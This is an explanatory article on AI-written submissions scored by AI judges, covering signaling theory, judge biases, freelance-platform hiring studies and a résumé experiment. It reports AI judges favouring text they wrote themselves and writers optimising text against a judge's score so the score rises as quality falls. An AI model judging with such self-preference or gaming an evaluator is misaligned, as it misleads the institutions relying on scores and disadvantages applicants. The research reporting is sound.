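# AI-written submissions judged by AI evaluators

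## What the loop is and how a judged text can carry information

An AI evaluation loop forms when people use generative AI to write their submissions and the institutions that receive them use AI to judge them. The submissions include job applications, research papers, grant proposals, songs and web pages. Writers use AI because it saves time and often produces a better text. Employers, conferences, funders and online platforms use it because they receive more than their staff can read. These institutions want the text for what it shows about the worker or the research behind it, and it is unclear how much they can still learn from a text written by a machine.

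The generator is the model, or the person using a model, that writes the submission. The evaluator is the model or person that scores, ranks, filters or rejects it. In a closed loop, a model writes and a model judges, with little or no human reading in between. In a one-sided setting, only one side uses a model, as when an applicant drafts a letter with a chatbot and a recruiter reads it. Much of the research concerns one-sided settings, and its results may not hold in a closed loop. For example, a recruiter who has read two hundred similar letters may start to distrust all of them, but a model that scores each letter separately does not see the others.

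Economists call the text a signal, which is an observable feature of a submission that the evaluator uses to infer hidden quality. Informativeness is how well the signal, or the score based on it, predicts the quality the evaluator cares about.

### How a language model acts as a judge

To make a language model act as a judge, an institution writes instructions that set out the task, the criteria (often a detailed rubric) and the form of the answer, adds the submission, and takes the model's continuation of that text as the verdict. In one template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model gives its reasoning and then a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In another, it reads two texts and chooses the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both formats and a version in which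 the judge also receives a reference answer. Pairwise choice can pick up finer differences, but comparing every pair among 100 submissions takes 4,950 comparisons. Scoring each submission separately takes only 100 judgments, but it can miss subtle differences, and the scores may shift when the institution changes the judge model.

Zheng and colleagues tested judges on chatbot answers, so models did both the writing and the judging. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But factors unrelated to quality also affected its verdicts. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. They also padded 23 answers by repeating a list from each one in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while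 GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time.

Those models are long out of date, and the gap between them suggests that better judges resist crude padding. Sensitivity to layout has lasted longer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes pairwise judging, where researchers have found most of the known biases, from awarding points against fixed criteria. But a rubric also lists its options in some order, and in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a study of six judge models, reordering the rubric changed the top candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts.

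Adding judges helps less than one might hope. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) examined panels of 5 to 17 models on five benchmarks and found that the majority vote was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. Models share training data and stylistic preferences, so they can agree for the same wrong reason. A unanimous panel of models is therefore weaker evidence than a unanimous panel of people who reached their views independently.

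### Why a costly letter can separate applicants

Even a perfect judge can extract only the information that a text contains. The standard account of how information gets into a text is based on cost. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked what an employer who cannot observe productivity before hiring can learn from something applicants choose, such as their education.

In an invented example, a job is worth 60 to any applicant, and the employer offers it to anyone who sends a carefully tailored letter. Writing the letter takes time and effort worth 20 to an able worker and 80 to a less able one. An able worker therefore gains 40 by writing, while a less able worker would lose 20 and doesn't write. The employer hires the letter-writers, finds that they are all able, and keeps the policy. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable situation in which good and poor candidates choose different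 signals, so the employer can tell them apart. Here the employer learns from who wrote a letter, and the letter's contents hardly matter.

Suppose AI cuts the cost to 1 for both. Each gains 59 by writing, so everyone writes and the letter carries no information. Applicants still can't stop sending it, because an employer may treat a missing letter as a bad sign, and even a one-in-fifty chance of the job is worth 1.2, more than the letter costs. Spence had already pointed out that a job requirement can persist even if it conveys no information. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied a similar breakdown in written applications on the job platform Freelancer.com.

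The signal works as long as the value of the job lies between the two costs, so low cost alone did not break it. If AI had cut the costs to 5 and 65, only able workers would write, and they would save 15 each. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* takes the same condition from evolutionary biology, where a signal stays reliable only if it costs fakers more than it costs the honest.

A letter can also show interest in the job. Judd Kessler, an economist at the Wharton School, notes in a column for Knowledge at Wharton that an applicant who spent hours tailoring a letter probably wanted that particular job. When tailoring a letter takes little effort, this evidence is lost too, and would be even if the letters still ranked applicants perfectly by ability.

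An employer might respond by asking for more elaborate letters. Suppose each unit of elaboration costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 4. A letter of 15 units then costs the less able worker 60, just enough to make it not worth writing, and costs the able worker 15. If AI lowers the unit costs to 0.5 and 0.8, the employer has to ask for 75 units to keep the less able out, which costs the able worker 37.5. The letter still separates the two perfectly, and each unit costs both workers less than before. But the able worker's total cost is two and a half times as high, because the ratio of the two unit costs has fallen from 4 to 1.6.

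Two recent theoretical papers reach this result in fuller models. In Vaccari (2026), *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, companies sell writing assistance to applicants. Welfare can fall even when the employer still learns everyone's ability, because easier imitation raises the output needed to stand out. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), *AI and the Market for Signals*, workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. The most able workers buy none and, unless AI is very cheap, work harder than they did before it existed. Neither paper tests its model on data. In practice, there is a limit to how good a cover letter can be, and once letters reach it, an employer needs other evidence, such as Vaccari's example of a supervised work trial. Kessler suggests recommendations, which impose a different burden because a former employer has to stand behind them, whether a person or an AI wrote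 them.

Losing a signal does not necessarily hurt applicants. In Spence's numerical example, half the workers produce 1 and half produce 2, and education costs the less productive workers twice as much as it costs the others. If nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. If education separates the groups, the less productive earn 1. The more productive earn 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education, which leaves them less than 1.5, so both groups are better off without the signal. Spence conceded that the example leaves out the benefit of putting the right people in the right jobs, which could be large.

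The theory also assumes that evaluators learn. Spence's employer sees how each group of hires performs and revises its beliefs about what the signal means. People may be slow to do this. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that readers form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages even though AI use is widespread. A language model working from fixed instructions learns nothing from how hires perform unless someone collects the results and changes the instructions or the model. A closed loop could therefore keep rewarding elaborate letters long after they stopped predicting performance.

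### When AI makes a signal better or worse

What an evaluator can learn from a text depends only partly on the effort it took to write, because the text also reflects things the evaluator doesn't care about. An engineer's letter may read badly because the engineer writes in a second language. AI can remove this noise, or it can hide the substance.

AI can make scores track quality more or less closely, depending on what it changes in the text. Suppose an applicant's score is quality plus polish, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 1/√2, or 0.71. If AI evens out polish, so that its standard deviation falls to 0.2, the correlation rises to 1/√1.04, or 0.98. If AI instead writes most of the substance, so that the score is 0.2 times quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.2/√0.29, or 0.37.

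| | Correlation of score with quality | Uncertainty about quality that remains | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.71 | 50% | 1.41 |
| AI evens out polish | 0.98 | 4% | 1.02 |
| AI hides substance | 0.37 | 86% | 0.54 |

The third column is one minus the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variance in quality that the score leaves unexplained. The last column shows the effect of quality compression, the narrowing of visible differences when AI lifts weak submissions close to strong ones. Scores bunch together in both AI cases, although they give the evaluator almost complete information about quality in one case and very little in the other. An institution whose applications all look alike can't tell from that alone which case it is in. Compression does no harm by itself if the evaluator can measure finely enough. It does harm in the bottom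 row because the noise is two and a half times as large as the remaining differences in quality.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) uses a similar model, in which a pitch reflects the sender's effort and expertise, a boost from AI that differs from person to person, and random noise. AI's effect on screening depends mostly on the covariance between boost and expertise. If AI helps experts much more than non-experts, the two groups' pitches differ more and screening improves. If it helps both groups about equally, or helps non-experts somewhat more, screening gets worse.

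They tested this in 2023, in a one-sided setting with human judges. In the study, 343 job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches unaided and could then improve them with ChatGPT. Each person wrote both in a field they had worked in and in one they had not. Then 801 evaluators with hiring or investing experience estimated whether the writer had a background in the field, giving 6,440 evaluations in total. Access to ChatGPT made the pitches better and more alike, and lowered screening accuracy by 4% to 9%. Evaluators also became 6% to 9% more likely to want costlier evidence, such as a background check.

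For writers from non-English-speaking countries, accuracy went up. Cowgill and colleagues explain this by their finding that ChatGPT helped experts from these countries more than non-experts, perhaps because the experts knew the vocabulary of their field and could steer the tool. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can improve a signal, but not that it does so by evening out polish, with ChatGPT clearing away bad English that hid expertise. The main result also calls for caution, because the estimated covariance for the whole sample was slightly negative but not clearly different from zero (−0.012, p = 0.072), and because the researchers told evaluators which pitches had ChatGPT's help, which a real employer seldom knows.

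### The arms race

Each applicant may have good reason to use AI, whatever it does to the evaluator's information. Suppose two applicants compete for a prize worth 10, and using AI costs 1. If both use it or neither does, each wins half the time. If only one does, that applicant wins 90% of the time. The table gives one applicant's expected payoff.

| | Rival does not use AI | Rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
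| Applicant does not use AI | 5 | 1 |
| Applicant uses AI | 8 | 4 |

Using AI is the better choice whatever the rival does. It gives an applicant 8 instead of 5 if the rival doesn't use AI, and 4 instead of 1 if the rival does. Both applicants therefore use it and end with 4 each, although they would have had 5 each if neither had. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. It is the simplest form of an arms race, in which each side's effort provokes more effort from the other, leaving both worse off.

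Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, finds the same pattern in a theoretical model of research assistants competing for a fixed number of PhD places. When AI makes all the assistants more productive, the number of strong applications rises, and any given application is less likely to succeed. The assistants can end up worse off even though they produce more.

The bad outcome depends on AI having no other benefit. If using it also saved each applicant effort worth 2, both would end with 6 and the race would leave them better off. The submitted work may also be valuable in itself, since people may enjoy a song that won no prize, though a losing cover letter is of no use to anyone. Cetemen and Ozdenoren find that everyone can gain when the work has value of its own and AI is cheap. In education, where they assume the work has no market value, they find that no worker gains as long as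 the signal still separates workers.

The game also has only two applicants, but the number tends to grow when writing takes less effort. Kessler notes that a firm may already have to sort through 250 or more candidates for a role, and that one candidate can now send out hundreds of tailored letters. This causes congestion, the harm done when more submissions arrive than the evaluator can examine properly. An overloaded evaluator has an obvious reason to automate, and once it does, applicants have a reason to write for the machine.

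### Goodhart's law and the ways a loop can fail

Writing for an AI judge is subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Suppose an employer notices that past applicants who mentioned details of the job turned out to be better workers, and tells its AI judge to reward such details. The pattern held among past applicants because they weren't writing with that rule in mind, but new applicants, or their models, will soon put such details in every letter.

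Spence's model shows why Goodhart's law describes a tendency, not a certainty. In the separating equilibrium, everyone knows that the employer rewards the letter, yet the letter is still informative because faking it would take the less able more effort than the job is worth. Goodhart's law applies most strongly where faking is easy. An AI judge can make it easier still, because a generator with access to the same or a similar model can test many drafts before submitting one, which is hard to do with a human reviewer. In experiments that optimise text against a judge's score, the score can keep rising after true quality starts to fall.

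A loop can fail in several separate ways:

- Lost separation: good and poor candidates send the same signal, so the evaluator can no longer tell them apart.
- Self-preference: an evaluator model favours text it generated over equally good text from a person or another model.
- Gaming: writers or their models change a submission so that its score rises without a matching rise in quality.
- Congestion: more submissions arrive than the evaluator can examine properly.
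- Homogenisation: submissions or reviews become more alike because the same few models write them.

These failures need different remedies. Limiting the number of submissions would reduce congestion but not gaming. Removing self-preference from a judge would make it fairer but would not restore information the letters have lost. Self-preference is hard to establish. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favor its own. They concluded that their data could not show whether the models had a self-preference. Later experiments, including one on résumés, measured it more directly.

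Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur in models when developers train them, over several generations, on text that earlier models generated. An evaluation loop also involves models working on the output of models, but it can fail without any training. If one unchanged model writes job applications and another judges them, the wrong applicant can get the job. Both problems can occur together if developers later train on the texts that AI judges accepted, but an institution that keeps all generated text out of its training data could still be unable to tell its applicants apart.

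## Freelance job proposals when writing became almost free

Applicants on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short digital jobs, send employers a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert used the platform's records to compare what employers could learn from these proposals before and after language models could write them. Human employers judge the proposals, so the study isolates the effect of AI writing from that of AI evaluation. An algorithm ranks the applications, but it relies mostly on the freelancer's reputation and past work and ignores the proposal text.

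The records cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, each with a budget of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT roughly halfway through this period, on 30 November 2022. In April 2023 the platform added its own AI tool, which drafts a proposal in one click from the job post and the freelancer's profile. Employers can't see who has used it. Even before then, proposals averaged only 89 words, and freelancers took only about a minute and a half to read a post and write one.

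### How to measure a tailored proposal

Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, give each proposal 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine criteria. Five criteria measure tailoring: whether the freelancer has read the post, avoided boilerplate, understood the goal, understood how complex the task is, and shown initiative. The other four are generic: relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring points count double, and the researchers rescale the total from 28 points to 18. If a proposal differs by less than 4% from another by the same freelancer, its tailoring points drop to zero. A freelancer who pastes one excellent generic proposal into every application therefore gets 8 of the 28 points, which rescales to 5.1, almost exactly the average score before ChatGPT.

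The researchers ran the scoring model on old records, so it played no part in the hiring. On a small sample, its scores agreed with a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores agreed with each other.

The measure of effort was the time between a freelancer's first click on the job post and the submission, keeping only values from 4 seconds to 12 minutes. This is crude, because a freelancer may be interrupted while writing, and about 30% of applications have no usable value. Still, the measure is related to the score, which rose by about 0.4 points when the same freelancer spent twice as long on a proposal.

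### What changed after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as a $26 lower bid did, when the average bid was about $149. Employers were paying for the tailoring, and their willingness to pay for the generic criteria was not clearly different from zero. They had good reason to value higher scores, since each extra point went with a 1.6 percentage-point higher chance that the freelancer they hired would finish the job with a five-star rating. That figure fell by 41% when Galdin and Silbert controlled for effort, so the proposal was useful in large part because it showed how much effort the freelancer had made.

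| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Cut in bid worth as much as a one-standard-deviation better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Cut in bid worth as much as a one-standard-deviation better reputation | $28 | $46 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job per extra point of score | +1.6 points | +0.3 points (not clearly different from zero) |

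The later figures come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024, except for the number of applications, which covers the whole period since ChatGPT's release. The last row is based on only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out the earlier value of 1.6.

Proposal scores became more spread out after ChatGPT's release, so a narrowing of quality can't explain why proposals stopped predicting who would do the job well. Proposals from the platform's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, while many freelancers kept sending generic ones. Employers could tell proposals apart more easily than before, but they could no longer use the differences to identify good workers.

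The text of a proposal no longer indicated the effort behind it. Among proposals drafted with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower. Yet effort still predicted five-star work almost as well as before. The platform's click records still measured effort, but employers couldn't see them. Publishing those records might not help for long, since freelancers could leave the page open to make it look as if they had spent more time.

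It is less clear why employers in 2024 would still pay $15 more for a better proposal when it predicted nothing about the finished job. They may have been slow to learn this. Before ChatGPT, a score three points higher went with a 30% to 40% higher chance of being hired. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the platform launched its own tool. Or employers may have valued a tailored proposal as a sign of something star ratings don't capture, such as how easy the freelancer is to deal with.

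### Working out ability from behaviour

Comparing the two periods can't show how many able freelancers lost work, because the platform doesn't record ability and much else changed at the same time. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT.

In the model, each freelancer has an ability, *a*, and a cost, *c*, which is the lowest payment at which the job is worth taking. The freelancer knows both, but knows nothing about the rivals, and chooses a bid, *b*, and an amount of effort, *e*. If P is the chance of being hired, the expected payoff is

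P(*b*, *e*) × (*b* − *c*) − *e*² / (2 exp(*a*))

The last term is the cost of effort, which freelancers bear whether or not they get the job. As in Spence's model, it is lower for more capable freelancers. A proposal's score depends on effort and some luck. The employer sees each freelancer's bid, score and public facts such as country and reputation. The employer estimates ability from the score and the public facts, then hires the freelancer with the best balance of expected ability and price, or hires nobody.

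The researchers estimated the model by working backwards from freelancers' choices to their costs and abilities. They used hiring records to measure how P varies with the bid and with effort, and they assumed that freelancers choose the bid and effort that suit them best.

Suppose a freelancer who bids $100 has a 4% chance of getting the job, and each extra dollar would lower that chance by 0.05 percentage points. Asking for $1 more would bring in an average of 4 cents but lose 0.05% of the profit on the job. These balance only if the profit is $80, so the freelancer's cost must be $20. Now suppose another minute of effort would raise the chance of being hired by half a percentage point. With a profit of $80, that minute is worth 40 cents, so effort must be costing the freelancer 40 cents a minute when they stop. A rival with the same odds and profit who stopped sooner must find effort more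 costly, so their estimated ability is lower.

"Ability" here means whatever makes a person willing to put effort into a proposal, so a freelancer with a free afternoon could look able. The researchers correct for some people producing better proposals in the same time, but their evidence linking "ability" to real skill is mainly that effort predicted five-star work.

On these estimates, employers would pay $52 more for a freelancer one standard deviation higher in ability. The proposal was never a very precise signal of ability, since its score had a correlation of 0.55 with ability, which leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. But employers had little else to go on, because public facts about the freelancers explained only about 3%. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within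 a few minutes.

### The simulated market without proposals

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with no signal at all. Freelancers only bid, and employers judge ability from public facts alone.

| Outcome | Change when the signal disappears |
|---|---|
| How often employers hire freelancers in the top fifth by ability | −19% |
| How often employers hire freelancers in the bottom fifth | +14% |
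| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of posted jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Worker surplus (pay minus all costs, including the effort of applying) | −4% |
| Employer surplus (value of the work minus its price) | up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Employers get less able freelancers but barely lose, because lower bids roughly offset the drop in ability. The average winning bid falls from $108 to $103. Without a proposal to justify a higher price, able freelancers have to compete on price with the many other applicants for each job.

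Able freelancers also tend to have somewhat higher costs (the correlation is 0.19), perhaps because they have better uses for their time, so they can't cut their bids as far. Those in the top fifth for both ability and cost lose the most, with 24% fewer hires. The same correlation helps keep the total loss small, because the less able people who replace them give up less by taking the job. The effort freelancers no longer spend on proposals also offsets some of the loss. Employers in this market would have little reason to pay for a better test of ability, even though good freelancers would benefit from one.

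This result may depend on the kind of job. A freelancer's price can fall at once to reflect the employer's uncertainty, but many salaried jobs have fixed pay scales. In the model, each unit of ability is also worth the same amount. That may be reasonable for a $100 coding task, but one bad hire can do much more damage in a permanent job.

All these figures come from a simulation fitted to data from before ChatGPT, and they assume that the signal vanishes entirely. Employers in 2024 still gave some weight to proposals, so the simulation probably overstates how much information had been lost by then. It also holds everything else fixed, including the number of applicants, which doubled, and leaves out any help that AI gives with the coding itself. In the raw data, winning bids fell by about 5% after ChatGPT, as in the simulation, but bids in general fell by almost as much, so the match is only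 weak evidence that the simulation is right.

### Winners and losers from the platform's own tool

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same platform, over eight months around the launch of its writing tool. Human employers again judged the applications. Only freelancers on certain membership plans had access to the tool, so the researchers could compare how outcomes changed for freelancers with and without it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the launch, which may have affected the two groups differently, and the researchers had to assume that any such difference had settled within a month.

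They measured tailoring by counting the words a letter shares with the job post, giving rare words more weight. Using the tool raised this measure by about 1.4 standard deviations. It also raised the chance of a callback, in which the employer opens a private chat with the applicant, by 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%. This gain is large, but the estimate is statistically weak, and the effect of access on callbacks faded after two months. The effect on job offers was too imprecise to interpret. Part of the measured gain may also reflect callbacks lost by the comparison group, because both groups compete for the same jobs.

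Meanwhile, the letter became less useful as a signal. After the launch, tailoring's association with callbacks fell by 51%, and its association with job offers fell by 79%. These figures compare the whole market before and after the launch, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the comparison between groups. The tailoring measure also counts words shared with the job post, so applicants can easily inflate it by repeating the post, and employers may have been reacting to that. But Galdin and Silbert found a similar decline with a measure based on understanding of the task.

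Freelancers wrote only about 17% of applications with the tool (others may have used ChatGPT). Cui and colleagues use a simple model to explain how a minority can make letters less informative for everyone. Suppose the quality of an unaided letter is the writer's productivity plus noise, both with mean zero and equal variance. The best estimate of productivity is then half the letter's quality, so a letter of quality 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.25. Now half of all applicants, chosen at random, get a tool that adds 1 to the quality of any letter. An employer who sees a letter of quality 0.5 has to allow for an even chance that the tool helped, so the estimate drops to 0, and a writer without the tool is worse off despite doing nothing differently. An equally good writer with the tool sends a letter of quality 1.5, which gives an estimate of 0.44.

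Employers instead relied somewhat more on past ratings. The association between a freelancer's review-score rank and callbacks rose by 5%, while the association with job offers didn't change. Galdin and Silbert estimate a larger shift, from $28 to $46 for a one-standard-deviation better reputation. Either shift hurts newcomers, who have no ratings yet and can no longer make up for that with a careful letter. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall share of jobs that employers filled or that freelancers completed.

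Most users of the tool hardly edited its drafts, and freelancers sent more than 75% of AI-assisted letters within a minute of clicking on the tool. When a freelancer spent 3.5 minutes longer than usual on a draft, the chance of winning the job was 0.3 percentage points higher, on a base of 0.6%. Freelancers may edit more when a job suits them, so this does not show that editing helps. But it suggests that employers can still learn some of what they care about from an AI-drafted letter, and that neither measure of tailoring captures it.

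### Do employers still care who does the job?

If AI helps weak freelancers do the job itself, and not only write letters, it matters less whom an employer hires, and employers might pay less for tailoring as a result. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for this effect on Upwork, another large freelance marketplace, in records of 49,610 freelancers and 2.3 million contracts between 2021 and March 2026. They predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win from the freelancer's profile (self-description, education, work history and ratings) and hourly rate, and measured how much each of these contributed to the prediction. They then compared job categories in which AI can do more or less of the work.

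After ChatGPT's release, the importance of everything in a freelancer's profile except price fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed categories, relative to a category with no exposure. Price became about 1.1% more important. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang read this as commoditisation, meaning clients increasingly treat freelancers as interchangeable.

AI writing can't easily account for all of this, because profiles include degrees and past clients' ratings, which a chatbot can't supply. But Siddiq and Zhang did not observe proposals, and they took the profile texts from a single snapshot in March 2026, so those texts stand in for whatever clients read in 2021. Commoditisation also doesn't fit well with the rising value of reputation on Freelancer.com, since employers who thought freelancers were interchangeable would not pay more for a good record. The Freelancer.com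 evidence better fits the explanation that employers still want able people but have lost one way of finding them.

### Experiments in which writing help did no harm

The strongest opposing evidence predates ChatGPT. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023; cited in later papers as Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton) reports a field experiment with 480,948 people who joined a large online labour market in the summer of 2021. Half of them, chosen at random, saw suggestions on spelling, grammar and style as they wrote the profile that serves as their résumé. The tool did not generate text. Human employers made the hiring decisions without knowing who had received help.

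About 3% of the control group found work in their first month. Workers given the tool were 8% more likely to find work, in relative terms, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 13%. They did not apply for more jobs or ask for higher wages. After the job, employers rated the two groups almost the same, giving an average of 8.835 out of 10 to workers in the control group and 8.84 to those in the treated group. If good writing had been a signal of ability, the tool would have misled employers, and they should have been less satisfied with the treated workers.

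Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that good writing helps employers see what an applicant can do. They contrast this "clarity view" with the "signaling view", in which the writing is itself evidence of ability. On the clarity view, help with writing benefits both applicants and employers.

The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look. If the tool raised hiring by 8%, the extra hires make up only about 7% of all hires in the treated group, so they would have to be much worse than the rest to move the average. The confidence interval for the treated group's average goes down to 8.74, which would mean the extra hires scored about 1.3 points below the others. The researchers are more confident, and calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting extra hires who were 0.2 standard deviations worse. The experiment also can't show whether the extra hires displaced other applicants.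 Still, this very large randomised study followed people from writing a résumé to an employer's rating of their work, and found no sign of harm.

Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on cover letters for salaried jobs, reported in *Labor Market Signals*. In spring 2024, they recruited 137 students at two Dutch universities to write a letter to one of four large firms, including Philips and PwC. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT after a ten-minute guide to prompting, and the others could not. Two recruiters from the firm then graded each letter without knowing there were two groups.

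ChatGPT raised the letters' overall grade by 0.22 standard deviations, with the largest gains among the weakest letters. But the improvement was mostly in the opening and closing paragraphs. Recruiters' interest in interviewing a student depended mainly on the motivation section and the letter's clarity, and ChatGPT did not clearly improve either. It cut the rate of language errors by 39%, but it also used longer words and made the letters harder to read. The researchers found no significant effect on the likelihood of an interview and describe their estimate as negligible. But with so few students, the confidence interval runs from odds about a quarter lower to odds more than twice as high, so the experiment can't exclude a substantial benefit.

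In a second experiment, 401 recruiters read some of the same letters. Some learned which letters ChatGPT had helped write, and others learned only that it had helped with some. On average the labels made no difference, but recruiters who had them rated the best unaided letters more highly. Recruiters without labels identified AI-assisted letters no better than chance. Good writers who work alone therefore benefit only if someone confirms that they had no AI help. Abbas Nejad and colleagues put their results into a model of the job market and estimated that language models could reduce the market's efficiency by up to 0.8%. This is close to the 1% fall in total surplus that Galdin and Silbert estimated, but both figures depend heavily on the market models used.

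### What would reconcile the results

Differences in what each tool changed explain much of the disagreement. A grammar checker corrects the wording and leaves the applicant to decide what to say. Freelancer.com's tool supplies the tailoring, which used to require reading the job post. Galdin and Silbert found that employers paid for tailoring but not, as far as they could measure, for clean English and a professional tone, so a tool that improved only the English and tone would have left most of the signal intact. The students' letters fall between these two cases because ChatGPT improved the standard paragraphs and left the personal ones about as they were. However, those students used GPT-3.5, and a current model may well write a convincing account of an applicant's motivation.

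The studies also measure different things. An experiment that gives a tool to some applicants measures how much they gain over others, but not what happens when everyone has the tool and employers know it. Cui and colleagues saw both effects in one market: users of the tool got more callbacks, while the letter lost about half of its value as a signal. Van Inwegen and colleagues gave writing help to half of the newcomers to a market full of established workers and followed them for about a month, at a time when employers had little reason to distrust a well-written profile. The 8% gain they found could be real and still shrink if every applicant had the same help.

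How much an employer loses also depends on what other information it has about applicants. On the freelance platforms, ratings from past clients can partly replace the letter. Cui and colleagues note that first-time job seekers and college applicants have few equivalents, and suggest that the stable hiring rates on Freelancer.com may not carry over to them.

A decisive test would give a text-generating tool to every applicant in some randomly chosen job categories and to none in others, then follow the people hired until employers had rated their work. None of these studies does that. Galdin and Silbert come closest on outcomes, because they found that proposals stopped predicting five-star jobs, but they did not randomise. On present evidence, help with wording seems mostly harmless and may be good for people who write in a second language. Help that supplies the substance of an application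 benefits the individual user for a time but makes applications less informative for everyone.

People made the hiring decisions in all of these studies. As a side check, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters by the recruiters' criteria. ChatGPT wasn't told which letters it had helped write, yet it consistently gave those letters higher scores. The researchers call this a worrying bias. But the recruiters also gave the assisted letters somewhat higher grades, so the check can't separate self-preference from a real difference in quality.

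## Résumés screened by the model that wrote them

ChatGPT may have given higher grades to the student letters it had helped write simply because they were better. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) designed an experiment to separate self-preference from real differences in quality. Models both wrote and judged the text, but the experiment involved no employer or real vacancy.

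### Two summaries of the same person

The researchers started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers in 24 occupations had written before generative AI became common. They changed only the summary at the top, a paragraph, typically about 50 words long, in which applicants describe themselves. Each model read the rest of the résumé and wrote a new summary. The seven main models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo from OpenAI, LLaMA-3.3-70B from Meta, and Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers also used two much smaller LLaMA models to help show whether model size mattered.

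Each model then judged pairs of summaries of the same person. It had written one summary itself, and the other came from the applicant or a different model. The researchers randomised the order, and the judge replied "A" or "B" to say which candidate was stronger. A judge assessing only the person would have had no reason to favour either summary.

However, the judge didn't see the rest of the résumé, and a model can fill a summary with facts that the applicant left out. In one example, the applicant's own summary mentions a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o's version lists a degree, two languages, Microsoft Office and four previous occupations. A judge looking for skills and experience could reasonably pick GPT-4o's version, whoever wrote it.

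A second version of the experiment largely avoids this problem. Each model revised the applicant's own summary, with instructions to keep every claim and add none. This is also closer to what people do when they ask a chatbot to polish their résumé.

### What a 67% to 82% preference means

Let S be 1 if the judge wrote a summary and 0 if it did not, and let Y′ be 1 if the judge chose that summary. The simplest measure of self-preference is

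P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0)

The score is how often a judge picks its own summary minus how often it picks the other one. A judge that picks its own 91% of the time scores 91 − 9 = 82 percentage points, and a judge with no preference scores zero. The university's announcement, Robert H. Smith School of Business' *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026), calls the results "self-preference rates", so readers can easily mistake them for the share of pairs in which a judge picked its own summary. Scores of 67 to 82 points mean that judges picked their own in about 83% to 91% of pairs.

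This simple gap would also appear if the models just wrote better summaries. The second measure therefore looks only at summaries that are the better one of their pair (Y = 1):

P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1)

Suppose people prefer the AI summary in 60 of 100 pairs and the applicant's in 40. A judge that always agrees with them has a simple gap of 20 points, but its second gap is zero because it picks the better summary every time. Another judge picks 57 of the 60 better AI summaries and 10 of the 40 better human ones. Its second gap is 95% − 25%, or 70 points.

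Quality is hard to observe, so Xu and colleagues approximated the second measure in two ways. One was a regression that adjusts for differences in the summaries' length, vocabulary, grammar, tone and consistency with the rest of the résumé. The table shows the regression results as the judge's preference for its own text over the applicant's, in percentage points. The figures for revised summaries are calculated from the regression coefficients in the paper's appendix.

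| Judge | Model wrote a new summary | Model revised the applicant's summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 26 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 12 | 3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | −1 | −6 |

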